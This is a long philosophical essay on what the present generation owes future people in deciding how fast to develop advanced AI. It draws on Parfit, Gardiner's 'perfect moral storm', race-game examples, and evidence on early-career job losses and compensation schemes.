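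Larry Temkin suggests that when all three outcomes are available, the complaints of Tom, Dick and Harry cancel out. Parfit rejects this as a claim about which outcome is best but allows a similar claim about what people ought to do. He also accepts that we may owe more to the living than the goodness of outcomes suggests. If Jack is seventy and about to die, it is plausible that we should give him one more year rather than ensure that the next person to exist lives to eighty instead of sixty. Parfit's principle therefore doesn't require anyone to sacrifice the man of 78. But he warns that if every generation favours its own members in this way, each may leave the next worse off until together they "wreck the Earth".

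A principle that covers extinction has to count benefits to additional people. This seems to imply that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and thought his principle could help to avoid it. But anyone who objects to adding up the claims of different people will distrust an argument against extinction that depends on how many lives extinction would prevent.

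Some other objections to extinction do not rely on possible people. Meyer cites the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that much of what we value presupposes that others will live after us. A scientist starting forty years of work on a disease would have less reason to continue if she knew humanity would end with her. Meyer also describes a duty to respect what earlier people handed down and the projects of living people, by not wilfully destroying what those projects depend on. We owe these duties to the living and the dead, whose identities are fixed. These objections count against an announced or deliberate end to humanity, but Scheffler's argument has less force against a sudden one that nobody foresaw.

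### What rests on today's children

An eight-year-old alive today exists whether or not there is a pause. If a launch kills her at eighteen, it is worse for her in the ordinary sense. Meyer discusses a definition that counts a person as harmed if she either falls below the threshold or ends up worse off than she would have been. On one reading, the objection is stronger when both are true. A child who spends her life under a brutal regime would then have a stronger complaint than her grandson, who can appeal only to the threshold.

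The date of a catastrophe affects how much the case for caution can rest on children born between now and then. At about 130 million births a year, some 1.3 billion people will be born in the next ten years. If everyone died in 2036, they would make up about one in seven of the dead, and the rest would be people alive today. The case for avoiding that disaster therefore hardly needs an answer to the non-identity problem. Among people alive today, it rests most on the young, who have the most to lose.

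If the catastrophe came in sixty years, the eight-year-old would be 68 and, with ordinary medicine, would lose about ten years of life instead of sixty. If it came in 150 years, she would have died long before. Everyone it killed or trapped might never have existed under a different decision, so a person who cared only about today's children would have no reason to prevent it.

Life extension would change this. At the low death rate Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, about 90% of today's children would still be alive after 150 years, so they could complain in their own names about a lock-in in 2176. But a woman who died in a disaster at 158 would have lived about twice as long as she could have expected without AI, so she could not complain that the launch left her worse off than if AI had never been built. She could still complain that a two-year pause would have given her the long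 life without the disaster, if that was true.

Today's children can also support a case for people who do not exist yet, because generations overlap and many decisions about later people can wait until those people exist. Once Rosa is born, switching off a harmful AI system can no longer change who she is, so anyone who keeps it running can harm her in the ordinary way. This argument requires that people can still switch the system off. It fails under lock-in, when future people need it most, because the last free decision comes before they exist.

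An indirect argument goes further. Today's children will have duties to their own children, and a launch that took away all control over institutions would leave them unable to fulfil those duties. We owe it to children alive now to prevent this, and doing so also protects their descendants. Gheaus and Meijers think arguments from overlap can justify more than Gosseries allows, and they favour such arguments because they reduce the need for duties whose breach has no victim.

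Gosseries objects that this gives the wrong reason. He imagines a society with two racial groups in which a government justifies everything it does for one group by its duties to the other. Even if both groups received the same benefits, the explanation would leave something out. The problem also affects what we should do when the amount we owe depends on how many people there will be. If each later person should have a share of the energy available in the solar system, we cannot work out how much to leave by counting today's children. Some philosophers claim that including people whose identities are not fixed would make little difference to our climate duties. A similar claim is plausible for an AI disaster in ten years, but not for a dictatorship that lasts a thousand years.

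### Whether they are our equals

Even if future people can have complaints, those complaints may not count as much as those of the living. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that they do not yet count equally. He calls people who are likely enough to exist "expected persons" and thinks we have duties to them now, much as we can have a duty to a dead woman to respect her wishes. On his view, if we gamble with their interests for trivial gains, we wrong them immediately, even if a later generation repairs the damage.

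But Floris thinks expected persons have a lower moral status than actual ones. An opportunity to educate poor children is valuable only because educating them is valuable, so the opportunity is worth less than the education. Similarly, he argues, being expected to become a person matters only because being a person matters, so it gives a lower status. Luís is therefore not yet the equal of people living in 2026, though he will be anybody's equal when he is alive.

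Floris holds that a weighty interest of future people can take priority over a minor interest of the living, so a slightly better assistant would not justify a serious risk of lock-in. When the interests are equally weighty, the living have priority. In his example, a government may feed people who are hungry now instead of protecting distant people from the worst effects of climate change. The man of 78 would therefore come before someone whose life a disaster might cut short in 2150.

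Floris leaves open whether future people's status rises with their probability of existing. If it does, a launch with a 50% risk of extinction would lower later people's status by making them less likely to exist, and a reckless generation would owe its successors less because it was reckless. He could avoid this awkward result by giving equal status to everyone above a minimum probability. On a simpler view, future people will have equal rights once they exist, and those rights limit what we may do today. Floris rejects this view because it cannot explain how we wrong people now if the harm never comes. Someone who thinks that a risk wrongs nobody if it causes no harm can still accept it, and so keep equal rights without the concept of expected persons.

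The lucky gamble is a good test of what a person believes it means to wrong someone. If people in 2200 could resent a developer who risked their freedom but happened not to take it away, then wronging depends on how the developer treated whoever might come later, and Luís has a complaint. Otherwise, his complaint must rest on either a threshold that includes self-government or a theory of fair shares, and a painless end to humanity would not count as wrong under either.

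The importance of whether future people can complain depends partly on when we expect AI to cause harm. Someone who expects disaster by 2036 can argue for caution on behalf of people already alive. But if their main fear is lock-in in 2176, they need to explain what we owe to future people such as Luís, unless today's children will live to see it.

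## Whether AI repeats the intergenerational failure seen in climate change

The date of the harm also affects how much we should trust the people now deciding how fast to build advanced AI. Most of them would die with everyone else in a disaster that came by 2036, but if it came in 2176, they would probably have enjoyed the benefits and left the harm to others. People in that position have a motive to find arguments for haste convincing, so those arguments deserve more suspicion than usual.

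Climate change is the standard example of a generation in this position. In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, Gardiner (2006) tried to explain why governments found it so hard to act on global warming. He argued that climate change combines a global problem, an intergenerational problem and a lack of good theory, which together make it hard for people to act well even when they know what they ought to do.

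### Three storms

Climate change is hard to stop because its causes and effects lie far apart, a vast number of separate agents contribute to it, and existing institutions cannot make them stop. Across space, a power station in Ohio contributes to flooding in Bangladesh, and there is no world government to close it. Countries seem to face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather that all countries cut emissions than that none did, but each does better by not cutting its own, whatever the others do. Gardiner thinks countries could in principle solve this, because they also trade and need one another's help with security, so they could agree to punish those that break an agreement to cut emissions.

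The same three features do more damage across generations. Gardiner quotes the climate scientist David Archer's summary that carbon dioxide "sticks around for hundreds of years, plus 25% that sticks around for ever". People who burn fuel get cheap energy immediately, while most of the harm comes later, and politicians rarely look beyond the next few elections. Unlike countries, generations that never meet cannot form a union and act as one.

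The third storm is theoretical. Moral philosophers still disagree about scientific uncertainty, fairness between generations and people whose existence depends on our choices. Anyone who would rather not act can use these disagreements as an excuse.

### Why each generation passes the buck

Gardiner isolates the problem across time by imagining generations that do not overlap. In his "pure intergenerational problem", almost every generation would rather all generations restrained themselves than none did. Yet each generation, when its turn comes, does better by not restraining itself, whatever the others do.

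Suppose, with invented figures, that each generation gains 1 by polluting and imposes a cost of 3 on every later generation.

| Generation | All restrain themselves | All pollute |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | −2 |
| Third | 0 | −5 |
| Fourth | 0 | −8 |

The first generation is the exception implied by "almost every", because no earlier generation harmed it. By the time the third generation decides, its predecessors have already reduced its payoff by 6. It ends up with −6 if it restrains itself and −5 if it pollutes, so it pollutes too. Gardiner considers this worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because later generations cannot punish earlier ones or offer them anything in return.

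Gardiner (2026), in *We Never Had Paris*, calls the same pattern the "tyranny of the contemporary" and adds that it can occur over short periods and inside a single government or company. For example, a chief executive who will retire next year might cut safety research to raise this year's profits, leaving her successor with a system nobody understands.

### How far AI fits

In *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, a reply to critics, Gardiner names artificial intelligence as a plausible case of the perfect moral storm, alongside nuclear waste, soil erosion and financial deregulation. He does not develop the comparison there, but he expects most real cases to be impure versions of the model. AI is an impure case, and how well it fits the model depends on which harm we consider.

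| | Climate change | Early AI catastrophe | Lock-in and dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the benefits come | Now | Now, if at all | Now |
| When the harm comes | Over decades to thousands of years | Within years | Over decades to centuries |
| Who causes it | Billions of emitters | A few companies and states | A few companies and states, then everyone who relies on AI |
| What the decision-makers suffer | Little | As much as anyone | Little, and some of them gain |
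| What later people can undo | Some of it, slowly | Nothing, as there are no later people | Dependence at a rising cost, lock-in not at all |

The most hopeful difference between AI and climate change is the small number of actors involved. A few companies and governments could stop the largest AI training runs, whereas billions of people would have to change how they heat their homes to stop global warming. But responsibility spreads out again once a system is on sale. An article on AIhub describes an "accountability vacuum", in which no single person or company controls every step that leads to a harm, AI systems act faster than supervisors can step in, and the law assumes that humans make decisions one after another. For example, if an AI agent ruins a bank's customer, the bank and the developer can blame each other.

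Institutions for AI are weaker than those for the climate. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, contrasts the Paris Agreement and hundreds of billions of dollars of climate spending with "a handful of underfunded national AI Safety Institutes" and some voluntary commitments. He wants an international scientific panel on AI, like the one for climate change. Gardiner's work suggests that this would not be enough. A panel could measure a danger accurately without giving anyone the power to stop it. Gardiner cites the United Nations Environment Programme's finding that emissions reached a new high in 2024, nine years after the Paris Agreement, although the climate panel had been issuing warnings since 1990.

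Fritsch, one of Gardiner's critics, thinks any explanation of the climate failure must include capitalist markets. His point seems even stronger for AI, because companies competing for investment and customers have an immediate reason to hurry. Gardiner answers that the planned economies of the Soviet bloc had a poor environmental record too. Similarly, a government that nationalised its AI companies would remove shareholder pressure, but it could still want results before the next election or before a rival state got them.

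### When the decision-makers are in danger too

An early AI catastrophe would kill the people who caused it, so the harm would not fall only on later generations. This gives AI developers a selfish reason for caution that oil executives never had, though it may not be enough to make them cautious.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the heads of two rival companies each value their own survival at 100 and launching at another 10. Each launch carries a separate 5% risk of killing everyone. If both wait, each gets 100. If one launches alone, she can expect 0.95 × 110 = 104.5. If her rival launches, she can expect 95 by waiting and 0.95² × 110 = 99.3 by launching too. Each therefore launches whatever the other does, and both end up slightly worse off than if they had waited.

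With these values, neither rival would launch if the risk were above about 9.1%, and both would be satisfied with the race if it were below about 4.7%. Between those figures they face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, which living people can solve with inspections and penalties. Future people have more to fear when the risk is below about 4.7%. At 4%, for example, both rivals would be content to race, so neither would have a selfish reason to accept a treaty, even though later generations would gain almost nothing from the haste.

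If each also dreads being beaten, a race can start even at a risk that would otherwise deter them both. Suppose the risk is 10% and being beaten lowers a survivor's payoff by 5. If the rival waits, waiting gives 100 and launching gives 99. If the rival launches, waiting gives 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 and launching gives 0.9² × 110 = 89.1. Each will therefore wait if she trusts the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each give up and chase a hare. Proof that the other side had stopped might be enough to end the race.

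Gardiner (2013), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, allows that the stag hunt might fit climate change if governments already cared properly about later generations. It could fit an early AI catastrophe even if they did not, because they would be protecting themselves. But Gardiner also warns that the "stag" may be an agreement that benefits only people now alive, which he calls a shadow solution. With AI, the United States and China might agree to prevent any launch likely to kill everyone within ten years, present this as a gift to their grandchildren and do nothing about lock-in.

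Gardiner also doubts that fear for our own lives would make us treat later generations better. In the chapter *Saved by Disaster?*, Gardiner asks whether abrupt climate change would end political inertia, and considers how a stronger motive to adapt could conflict with concern for those generations. A frightened city might spend its money on sea walls and have none left for cutting emissions. The conflict could be worse with AI. A government that expected a rogue system within five years might give one agency permanent control of all advanced computing, or entrust its defence to an AI that nobody could remove. Either choice would make people alive today safer but leave their descendants locked into it.

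### Harms that arrive later

Gardiner's model of intergenerational failure fits gradually increasing dependence on AI well. In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, Gardiner uses the term "front-loaded goods" for things that benefit the generation that produces them and burden later ones. For example, a hospital that stops training radiologists saves money now but leaves later patients worse off. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, describes a similar loss in ethics, where people who let machines make moral decisions lose the practice they need to make such decisions well. Each generation could hand over a few more decisions and train fewer people to take them back, so the burdens would build up as they do in Gardiner's model.

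Lock-in also comes late, but it differs from climate change in two ways. First, every generation decides how much to pollute, whereas a permanent regime takes that kind of choice away from all later generations. One generation can create such a regime, while a pause in AI development lasts only if every later generation also resists the temptation to end it carelessly. Second, the people who create a lock-in may benefit from it for as long as they live. Longer lives would normally give leaders more reason to care about the distant future, because they would be there to suffer from their mistakes, but a ruler who expected to stay in power for centuries would not have that reason.

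A generation can also pass the buck by doing too little. Gardiner describes "back-loaded goods", which burden one generation and benefit later ones, and thinks selfish generations will produce too few of them. Advanced AI could be one of these goods if people alive today bore the dangers of introducing it and their descendants inherited a safe and wealthy world, and refusing ever to build it would then be the selfish choice.

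Delaying AI could also repeat this failure. Bostrom described endless delays in which each group of decision-makers leaves the launch to a later one. Later people gain from the wait if researchers use the time to make AI safer, but if researchers learn nothing, each group has only moved the danger to its successors. A government that paused AI development might look cautious, but it would be passing the buck if it also cut its budget for safety research.

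### Signs of moral corruption

Gardiner thinks that people who exploit their successors will want to hide this from others and themselves. He calls the result moral corruption and lists eight ways it can happen: distraction, complacency, unreasonable doubt, selective attention, delusion, pandering, false witness and hypocrisy. His list does not include false urgency. Polluters gain from slow decisions, so false urgency would hardly help them, but it could help a company that wants to launch an AI system before anyone has checked it. A fair test for this corruption in decisions about AI should therefore include false urgency and apply to both sides.

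Selective attention is easy to find. Slides for a Stanford University course quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who says that "Our enemy is the precautionary principle", and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who says that when harms may be catastrophic, "a lack of scientific certainty should not delay preventive measures". Andreessen's slogan does not address the concern of someone who thinks a particular system may kill her. Bengio's statement leaves out the downsides the preventive measures might have, and an eighty-year-old with heart failure could use the same words to demand faster research on ageing. Both men have said much more elsewhere, but slogans reach more people than the arguments behind them.

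Chatonsky invests in AI companies but argues for caution, so he is at least not arguing for his own profit. He writes that the burden of proof should lie with "the people saying everything is fine". That makes his case too easy, because the best argument for speed is that AI is dangerous but so is waiting. He mentions the possible benefits to healthcare but does not count the people who would miss them if safeguards slowed development.

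Unreasonable doubt is harder to identify in AI than in climate science, where some people keep doubting no matter what the measurements show. Chatonsky himself accepts that the probability of losing control of AI is uncertain and that experts dispute how it would happen, so doubting the danger is not in itself dishonest. But a doubter who can't name a test result that would persuade her to stop a launch is no longer responding to evidence, and the same is true of a supporter of a pause who can't name a result that would persuade him to end it.

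People who call AI inevitable encourage complacency, since nobody has to justify something they could not have prevented. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, argues in a Carnegie Council podcast that people decide what to build and who benefits. Garibay-Petersen and Lorimer (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, likewise treat AI as a political idea that influential commentators use to mobilise people. One company cannot stop the others by stopping alone, but the claim that collective action could not stop them is weaker for AI than for fossil fuels, because so few companies are involved. Some supporters of caution mistakenly treat disaster as certain, which also makes it pointless to ask which safeguards work.

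Chatonsky points out that Sam Altman signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority while leading what Chatonsky considers the most aggressive company in the field. This could be hypocrisy, but there are other possible explanations. In *Comments on Stephen Gardiner's "We Never Had Paris"*, the philosopher Marion Hourdequin suggests that even people deeply concerned about the climate may be morally ambivalent. Altman may be similarly torn about AI, or he may believe that the world is safer if his company builds advanced AI before a more careless one does. If he believes this, he should be willing to say what he would do if his own company became careless, and to let someone else judge whether it had.

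Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, accuses big AI companies of using philanthropy to launder their reputations, with longtermism's concern for future people as their main ideological tool. Her charge does not refute longtermism, whose supporters mostly use it to argue for caution. But it does mean that a company should not get credit for caring about people in the year 3000 if its plans would leave people in 2150 without a say.

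The daily death toll is a real reason for urgency, and people are not corrupt for citing it. We can still ask whether they also support cheaper ways of saving the same lives, such as bed nets and vaccines. If a company mentions these deaths only when a regulator proposes a delay, its urgency probably has another source. Its argument may still be sound, but signs of corruption are a reason to check it again, preferably with someone who gains nothing from the answer.

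### Complacency without a motive

Kaas (2024), in *The perfect technological storm*, applies the image of converging storms to a different worry, that machines will replace human judgement. Following the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, he says that AI systems are very good at "reckoning", or calculation, but lack the ethical commitment that real judgement requires. People may still let these systems decide, for three reasons that reinforce one another: people cannot see how the systems work, they trust them too much, and nobody knows who is responsible for the result. Kaas calls the outcome moral complacency.

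A judge might use an AI system to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. She cannot inspect its reasoning, but it has usually been right, and if it is wrong, she can say she followed the recommended procedure. After a few years, she approves whatever it suggests. She has not exploited anyone, and the people she fails are her contemporaries.

Complacency is on Gardiner's list too, but he explains it differently. In his account, each generation ignores the problem because it benefits from doing so and the harm falls on later people. Kaas's complacency requires neither a motive nor a later generation, so it could develop even in a society that cared a great deal about its descendants. The remedies also differ, since stronger representation for future people would not help the judge. She needs a system that can explain its output and a rule that makes her answerable for the sentence. The two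 problems overlap when she retires and her successor has never decided a case without the machine.

### Who expects to be there

How much of Gardiner's diagnosis applies to AI depends on how soon the main harms come. Chatonsky writes that he used to think of superhuman AI as something for his grandchildren, but about a year before writing he concluded that it would come sooner. If he is correct, the danger falls on his own generation rather than a later one, which gives him a selfish reason to act.

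Whether AI repeats this failure also depends on whether the people making the decisions expect to suffer the consequences. Chatonsky quotes AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within thirty years. Altman is 41, so he could expect to live through nearly all of that period. The American president is 80 and would probably miss most of it. Both would have less reason to care about a danger spread evenly over a century. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% a year, it would add up to about 22% over the next 25 years and 63% over the next hundred, so almost two-thirds of the century's risk would come after the death of someone with 25 years left to live.

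Leaders may also fail to act on their citizens' concerns. Gardiner distinguishes a generation that cares only about itself from one that cares about its successors but has institutions that don't reflect this concern. He thinks the second problem matters more in the climate case. The Future of Life Institute's poll doesn't establish that the same is true of AI, because the Americans who favoured caution in it could have been thinking of their own safety. A better poll would ask how long a delay they would accept to prevent a disaster in 2150.

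If the main danger will come within a decade, people alive today can deal with it like any other threat to themselves, through treaties, inspections and penalties. If it will come much later, they also need institutions that make them take account of future people, who cannot bargain with them. Gardiner proposes a global constitutional convention to design such institutions. The convention would probably take many years, and an AI system that caused lock-in could be launched before it finished.

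## Who carries the burdens of the transition and who gets the benefits

A convention that protected later generations would still have to decide how much the living should give up for them. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant found it strange that earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones. He pictured many generations working on a building that only the last has the luck to live in. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, cites this alongside a remark by the Russian writer Alexander Herzen, who saw a kind of "chronological unfairness" in later people profiting from their predecessors' labour without bearing the same burdens.

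Both fast and slow development of advanced AI can burden people alive today for the benefit of later generations. If companies build it quickly, workers such as bookkeepers may lose their jobs, while the generation after them grows up with the benefits. If governments delay it for decades so that people born in 2060 inherit a safer technology, a man who is 78 today may go without treatments that might have saved him.

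Rawls thought the feeling that later generations benefit unfairly from the work of earlier ones was natural but misplaced. Nobody can change the order in which generations live, so that order is neither just nor unjust, though the way institutions respond to it can be. This is a good answer to Herzen, but it leaves most of the AI case open, because people choose how fast to develop AI. Governments and companies influence whether bookkeepers get two years or ten to find other work. Rawls also assumed that economic benefits can flow only forwards in time. If medicine let people live for 1,400 years, many of those who did the work would live to benefit from it, and their work would be more like an investment. The question of fairness would remain for those who died before the benefits arrived.

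Rawls first based the duty to save for later generations on people's affection for their descendants, and later on what people would want earlier generations to have saved. Pontin (2019), in *The role of previous generations in the just savings principle*, prefers the later test, partly because we know who our predecessors were and what they left us. We can apply it to history. Power looms ruined many British handloom weavers in the early nineteenth century. Most people today are presumably glad that Britain industrialised, but it is hard to see why they would want the weavers to have gone hungry when the mills' profits could have fed them. Few people would want doctors in the 1940s to have withheld penicillin for a generation to spare us a small risk, though more might if the risk had been enormous.

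Rawls objected to poorer generations making heavy sacrifices for successors who will be far better off. Even saving for just institutions has a limit, because the people choosing a savings rate must be able to accept it in good faith if they turn out to belong to the generation that has to save. For a dying man, giving up his only chance of treatment is about as large a sacrifice as anyone could make.

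### Dividing the bill

One familiar principle is that those who benefit should pay. Suppose AI saves a country's firms €10 billion a year, while its bookkeepers lose €2 billion a year in wages. The firms could compensate the bookkeepers in full and still be €8 billion a year better off.

Rawls discusses a stricter version of this idea, from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. Under it, a government may spend money on a new public good only if it also proposes a way of sharing the costs that nearly everyone accepts. If the project is worth doing, such a plan should exist. When someone claims that AI's gains will far exceed its losses, displaced workers could similarly reply that the winners can then afford to compensate the losers, and should agree to do so beforehand.

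Rawls allowed this test only where the existing distribution of wealth is just. Otherwise, a bookkeeper with no savings may accept a bad offer because she needs the money. The test also works only for losses that money can compensate for. No offer is likely to persuade a man who expects to die during a pause in AI development, or a mother who thinks launching advanced AI may kill her children.

Another principle is that those most able to pay should pay, rather than those who benefit most. A farmer in Malawi who gets free medical advice from a chatbot may gain more from AI than almost anyone and have nothing to contribute, while a Swiss heir who never uses it could contribute a great deal. Rawls denied that either principle has independent force, and thought fair taxes are whatever just institutions need. But his savings principle is close to ability to pay, because he expected poorer generations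 to save at a lower rate.

A third consideration is that no generation should fall below a decent minimum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, future people's claims become unreasonable when meeting them would push the living below such a level and improve future lives only trivially. Rawls set the minimum by the long-term prospects of the poorest, including those in later generations. He thought a government should raise it until the taxes either reduce the saving that justice requires or damage the economy so much that the poorest start to become worse off. This puts some limit on what displaced workers can demand, but it doesn't allow a government to leave them destitute in order to benefit future people who will be richer anyway.

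Sometimes a government can't bring everyone up to the minimum. Suppose it has €1 million, which could lift either 100 clerks who each need €10,000 or ten disabled workers who each need €100,000. A rule of bringing as many people as possible up to the minimum favours the clerks, though the disabled workers are much worse off. The encyclopedia calls this result troubling and describes a prioritarian alternative that still takes into account how many people are helped.

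Finally, people who lose their livelihoods because of someone else's gain seem to be owed compensation even if they stay above the minimum. Unlike the entitlement to a minimum, this claim depends on what caused the loss. A destitute clerk is entitled to help whether she lost her job to AI, a recession or bad luck, but if she is only poorer than before, whether she is owed compensation depends on who or what caused her loss.

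### Borrowing from a richer future

If later generations will be rich, a government could borrow to support displaced workers and to pay for medical care during a pause, and leave taxpayers in 2060 to repay the debt.

Even if a loan pays to retrain Inês, her teachers have to work now, and other people alive now have to give up whatever those teachers would otherwise have produced. Lenders do this willingly because later taxpayers will repay them or their heirs. If the lenders are citizens of the same country, later people owe the money to one another, so the debt alone doesn't make them poorer as a group. They are poorer if, for instance, the lenders would otherwise have invested in laboratories, or if the country owes the money to foreigners. The main way for people alive now to benefit from a richer future's wealth is therefore to invest a little less for it. This is roughly what Rawls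 meant when he called exchanges between generations "virtual", since they take place in the choice of a savings rate.

The debt is also risky because the burden of repaying it depends on how fast incomes grow. Suppose a government borrows €50,000 for one worker at 2% above inflation and lets the debt grow for 34 years, until 2060. It will then owe about €98,000 in today's money. Relative to income, the debt will be about 28% smaller than it was at the start if incomes have grown by 3% a year, but about 40% larger if they have grown by only 1%. Later people could repay it easily if AI had made them rich, but would find it hard if AI had gone wrong and they had to deal with the damage as well. A government could reduce this risk by tying repayments to economic growth, though lenders would probably charge more.

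Borrowed money cannot compensate a man of 78 who dies waiting for advanced AI, or a child killed by a reckless launch, though a government could pay their families. Philosophers disagree about whether the living can owe anything to the dead. If the living do have such duties, a government that promised the man it would look after his grandchildren should keep its promise, but that would not make up for his death. Compensation can make job losses fairer whether AI is launched sooner or delayed, but it does little to settle the conflict between people who may die waiting and people who may die because of a launch.

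### Who is losing so far

Economists can already measure some of the burdens on people alive today. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. The study divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do.

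The study finds no sign of mass unemployment. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others, compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025. Workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations gained about 10%.

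Firms did this mostly by hiring fewer young people. They did not dismiss more of them, and changes in base pay hardly explain the adjustment. This makes compensation difficult, because the usual schemes help people who have lost a job. Nobody can say who would have held the 21 jobs missing in that example. A graduate who sent out 200 applications and now works in a café has not lost a job, so she would not get redundancy pay. Help with training and first jobs for everyone her age would reach her.

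It is less clear that AI is to blame for the decline in early-career hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, point out that the occupations most exposed to AI are often those in which people began working from home after the pandemic. They study 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they estimate the two effects together, remote work still predicts a fall in early-career hiring, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring in Lambert and Schindler's data began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

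Pay data give some support to the same explanation. The economist Joshua Mask finds that new workers in occupations exposed to remote work earn less than others, but finds no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI (Temple University, *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers*, 2026).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this possibility with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. The next table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, in a set of firms the researchers could follow from 2018.

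| What the economists held constant | Relative fall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Remote work explains little of the gap here, but education explains about half, and the last figure is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The education result is hard to interpret because graduates may be struggling for some other reason, or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at university. In the second case, removing the effect of education also removes part of the effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They also report that exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT, and that the gap is larger in their sample, which has too many big firms, than in national surveys.

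Two of their findings are harder to explain by remote work alone: the gap kept widening until mid-2026, and employment fell most where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment held steady or grew, especially for older workers. Both explanations can also be true. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work broke junior jobs into routine pieces that a machine could later handle.

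The data give fairly strong evidence that young people entering some office jobs are struggling, and weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. Their hardship is enough to invoke a duty to keep people above a minimum, whatever the cause, but the case for a special tax on AI companies to compensate them depends on AI being the main reason. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* calls the problem organisational, since employers could redesign hybrid work around training and mentoring. That would be worth doing even if AI were half the cause.

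If AI is the reason young people are losing first jobs while experienced colleagues gain, it is burdening the members of the transition generation who also have the best chance of living to enjoy new medicine. A late start may not be unfair over a whole life if a 23-year-old catches up by thirty, but it would be if she never does.

### What would reach someone born in 2060

A girl born in Lilongwe, Malawi, in 2060 will have had no chance to bargain with the people who own AI companies today, and her country may have no AI company to tax.

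One proposal is a windfall commitment, in which a company promises to give away part of any profits above some very high level. The promise costs the company little when it is made, because profits that high may never come. If a company pledged a fifth of its annual profits above $500 billion and earned $1 trillion in a year, it would owe $100 billion, or about $12 for each person now alive. People living in 2060 would benefit only if the company were still that profitable and still honored the pledge, or if earlier payments had gone into things that last, such as a malaria vaccine or a good school. Shareholders would also have a much stronger motive to fight the pledge once payment was due.

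Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a permanent fund since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend. A government could do the same with shares in AI companies or taxes on their profits, and the fund would not depend on one company's success.

Suppose a world fund received $1 trillion in 2030 and earned 4% a year after inflation. If it paid out everything within ten years, the girl would inherit nothing from it directly. If it paid out only its earnings, it could distribute $40 billion a year indefinitely, or $4 a year for each of ten billion people. If it paid nothing until 2060, it would grow to about $3.2 trillion and could then pay each of them $13 a year, but people who died before then would get nothing, like the earlier generations in Kant's example who work on a building they never live in. To pay ten billion people $1,000 a year, the fund would need $250 trillion, about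 twice the world's present annual output. Such a fund could replace lost wages only if AI produced wealth on an unprecedented scale and the fund owned a large part of it.

Most governments that could set up a fund with AI money would have little reason to include workers in other countries. If an American system replaces a call-centre worker in Manila, an American fund would pay Americans. The principle that beneficiaries should pay applies internationally, but governments usually collect taxes only within their own borders.

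*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* proposes giving future generations access to AI instead of money. It argues that because developers train their systems on books, research and other writing produced over centuries, companies should not be able to sell the results only to those who can afford them. Patents and copyrights expire for a similar reason, and public libraries lend books to people who have written nothing themselves. People born later would have contributed nothing to the training data, but they would inherit a claim to it, as they do to the works of Shakespeare.

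The right also has an environmental side, because its proponents fear that unlimited use would exhaust energy that later people need. They would cap consumption and share out what remains. One option is max-min fairness, which raises the smallest user's share first. They also mention robot taxes and contributions to social care funds, but don't say how large these should be.

Their forecast of scarcity is shaky because it assumes that 1.47 billion phone users each send 60 requests a second at the same time, or 5.3 trillion requests a minute. Few people would ever need a phone to send requests that fast. If AI is cheap in 2060, the girl may have it without any right to it, but if it is scarce, the right could determine whether her school has a tutor as good as one in Zurich. Either way, access gives her no share in the profits and no say over how the system works. If its makers had built it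 to steer her values, as in Ouyang's example, guaranteed access would make things worse.

These proposals also depend on some institution still honouring them in 2060. A ruler whom nobody could remove could empty the fund and cut off access. Rawls counted knowledge, skills and culture among the things each generation should pass on, because just institutions depend on them. He thought great wealth was unnecessary and might be a hindrance. If nobody in 2060 knew how to run a court or a hospital without AI, people could all receive a generous dividend and still lack what he thought they were owed.

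### Extinction and injustice now

Some critics think that concern for people in 2060 or 3000 already takes too much attention away from the living. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, argue that dramatic warnings of extinction distract from a fair transition, especially for long-disadvantaged groups. They don't dismiss the danger but want it considered alongside AI's current harms, its possible benefits, and other threats such as drug-resistant infections.

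Jecker and colleagues argue that many of the loudest warnings about AI come from technology companies, which profit from it and so have a conflict of interest when they advise on its ethics. They also cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in which African and South American countries were not represented. Without input from such countries, developers in rich countries may overlook harms that appear when people use their systems in places with different needs and fewer resources.

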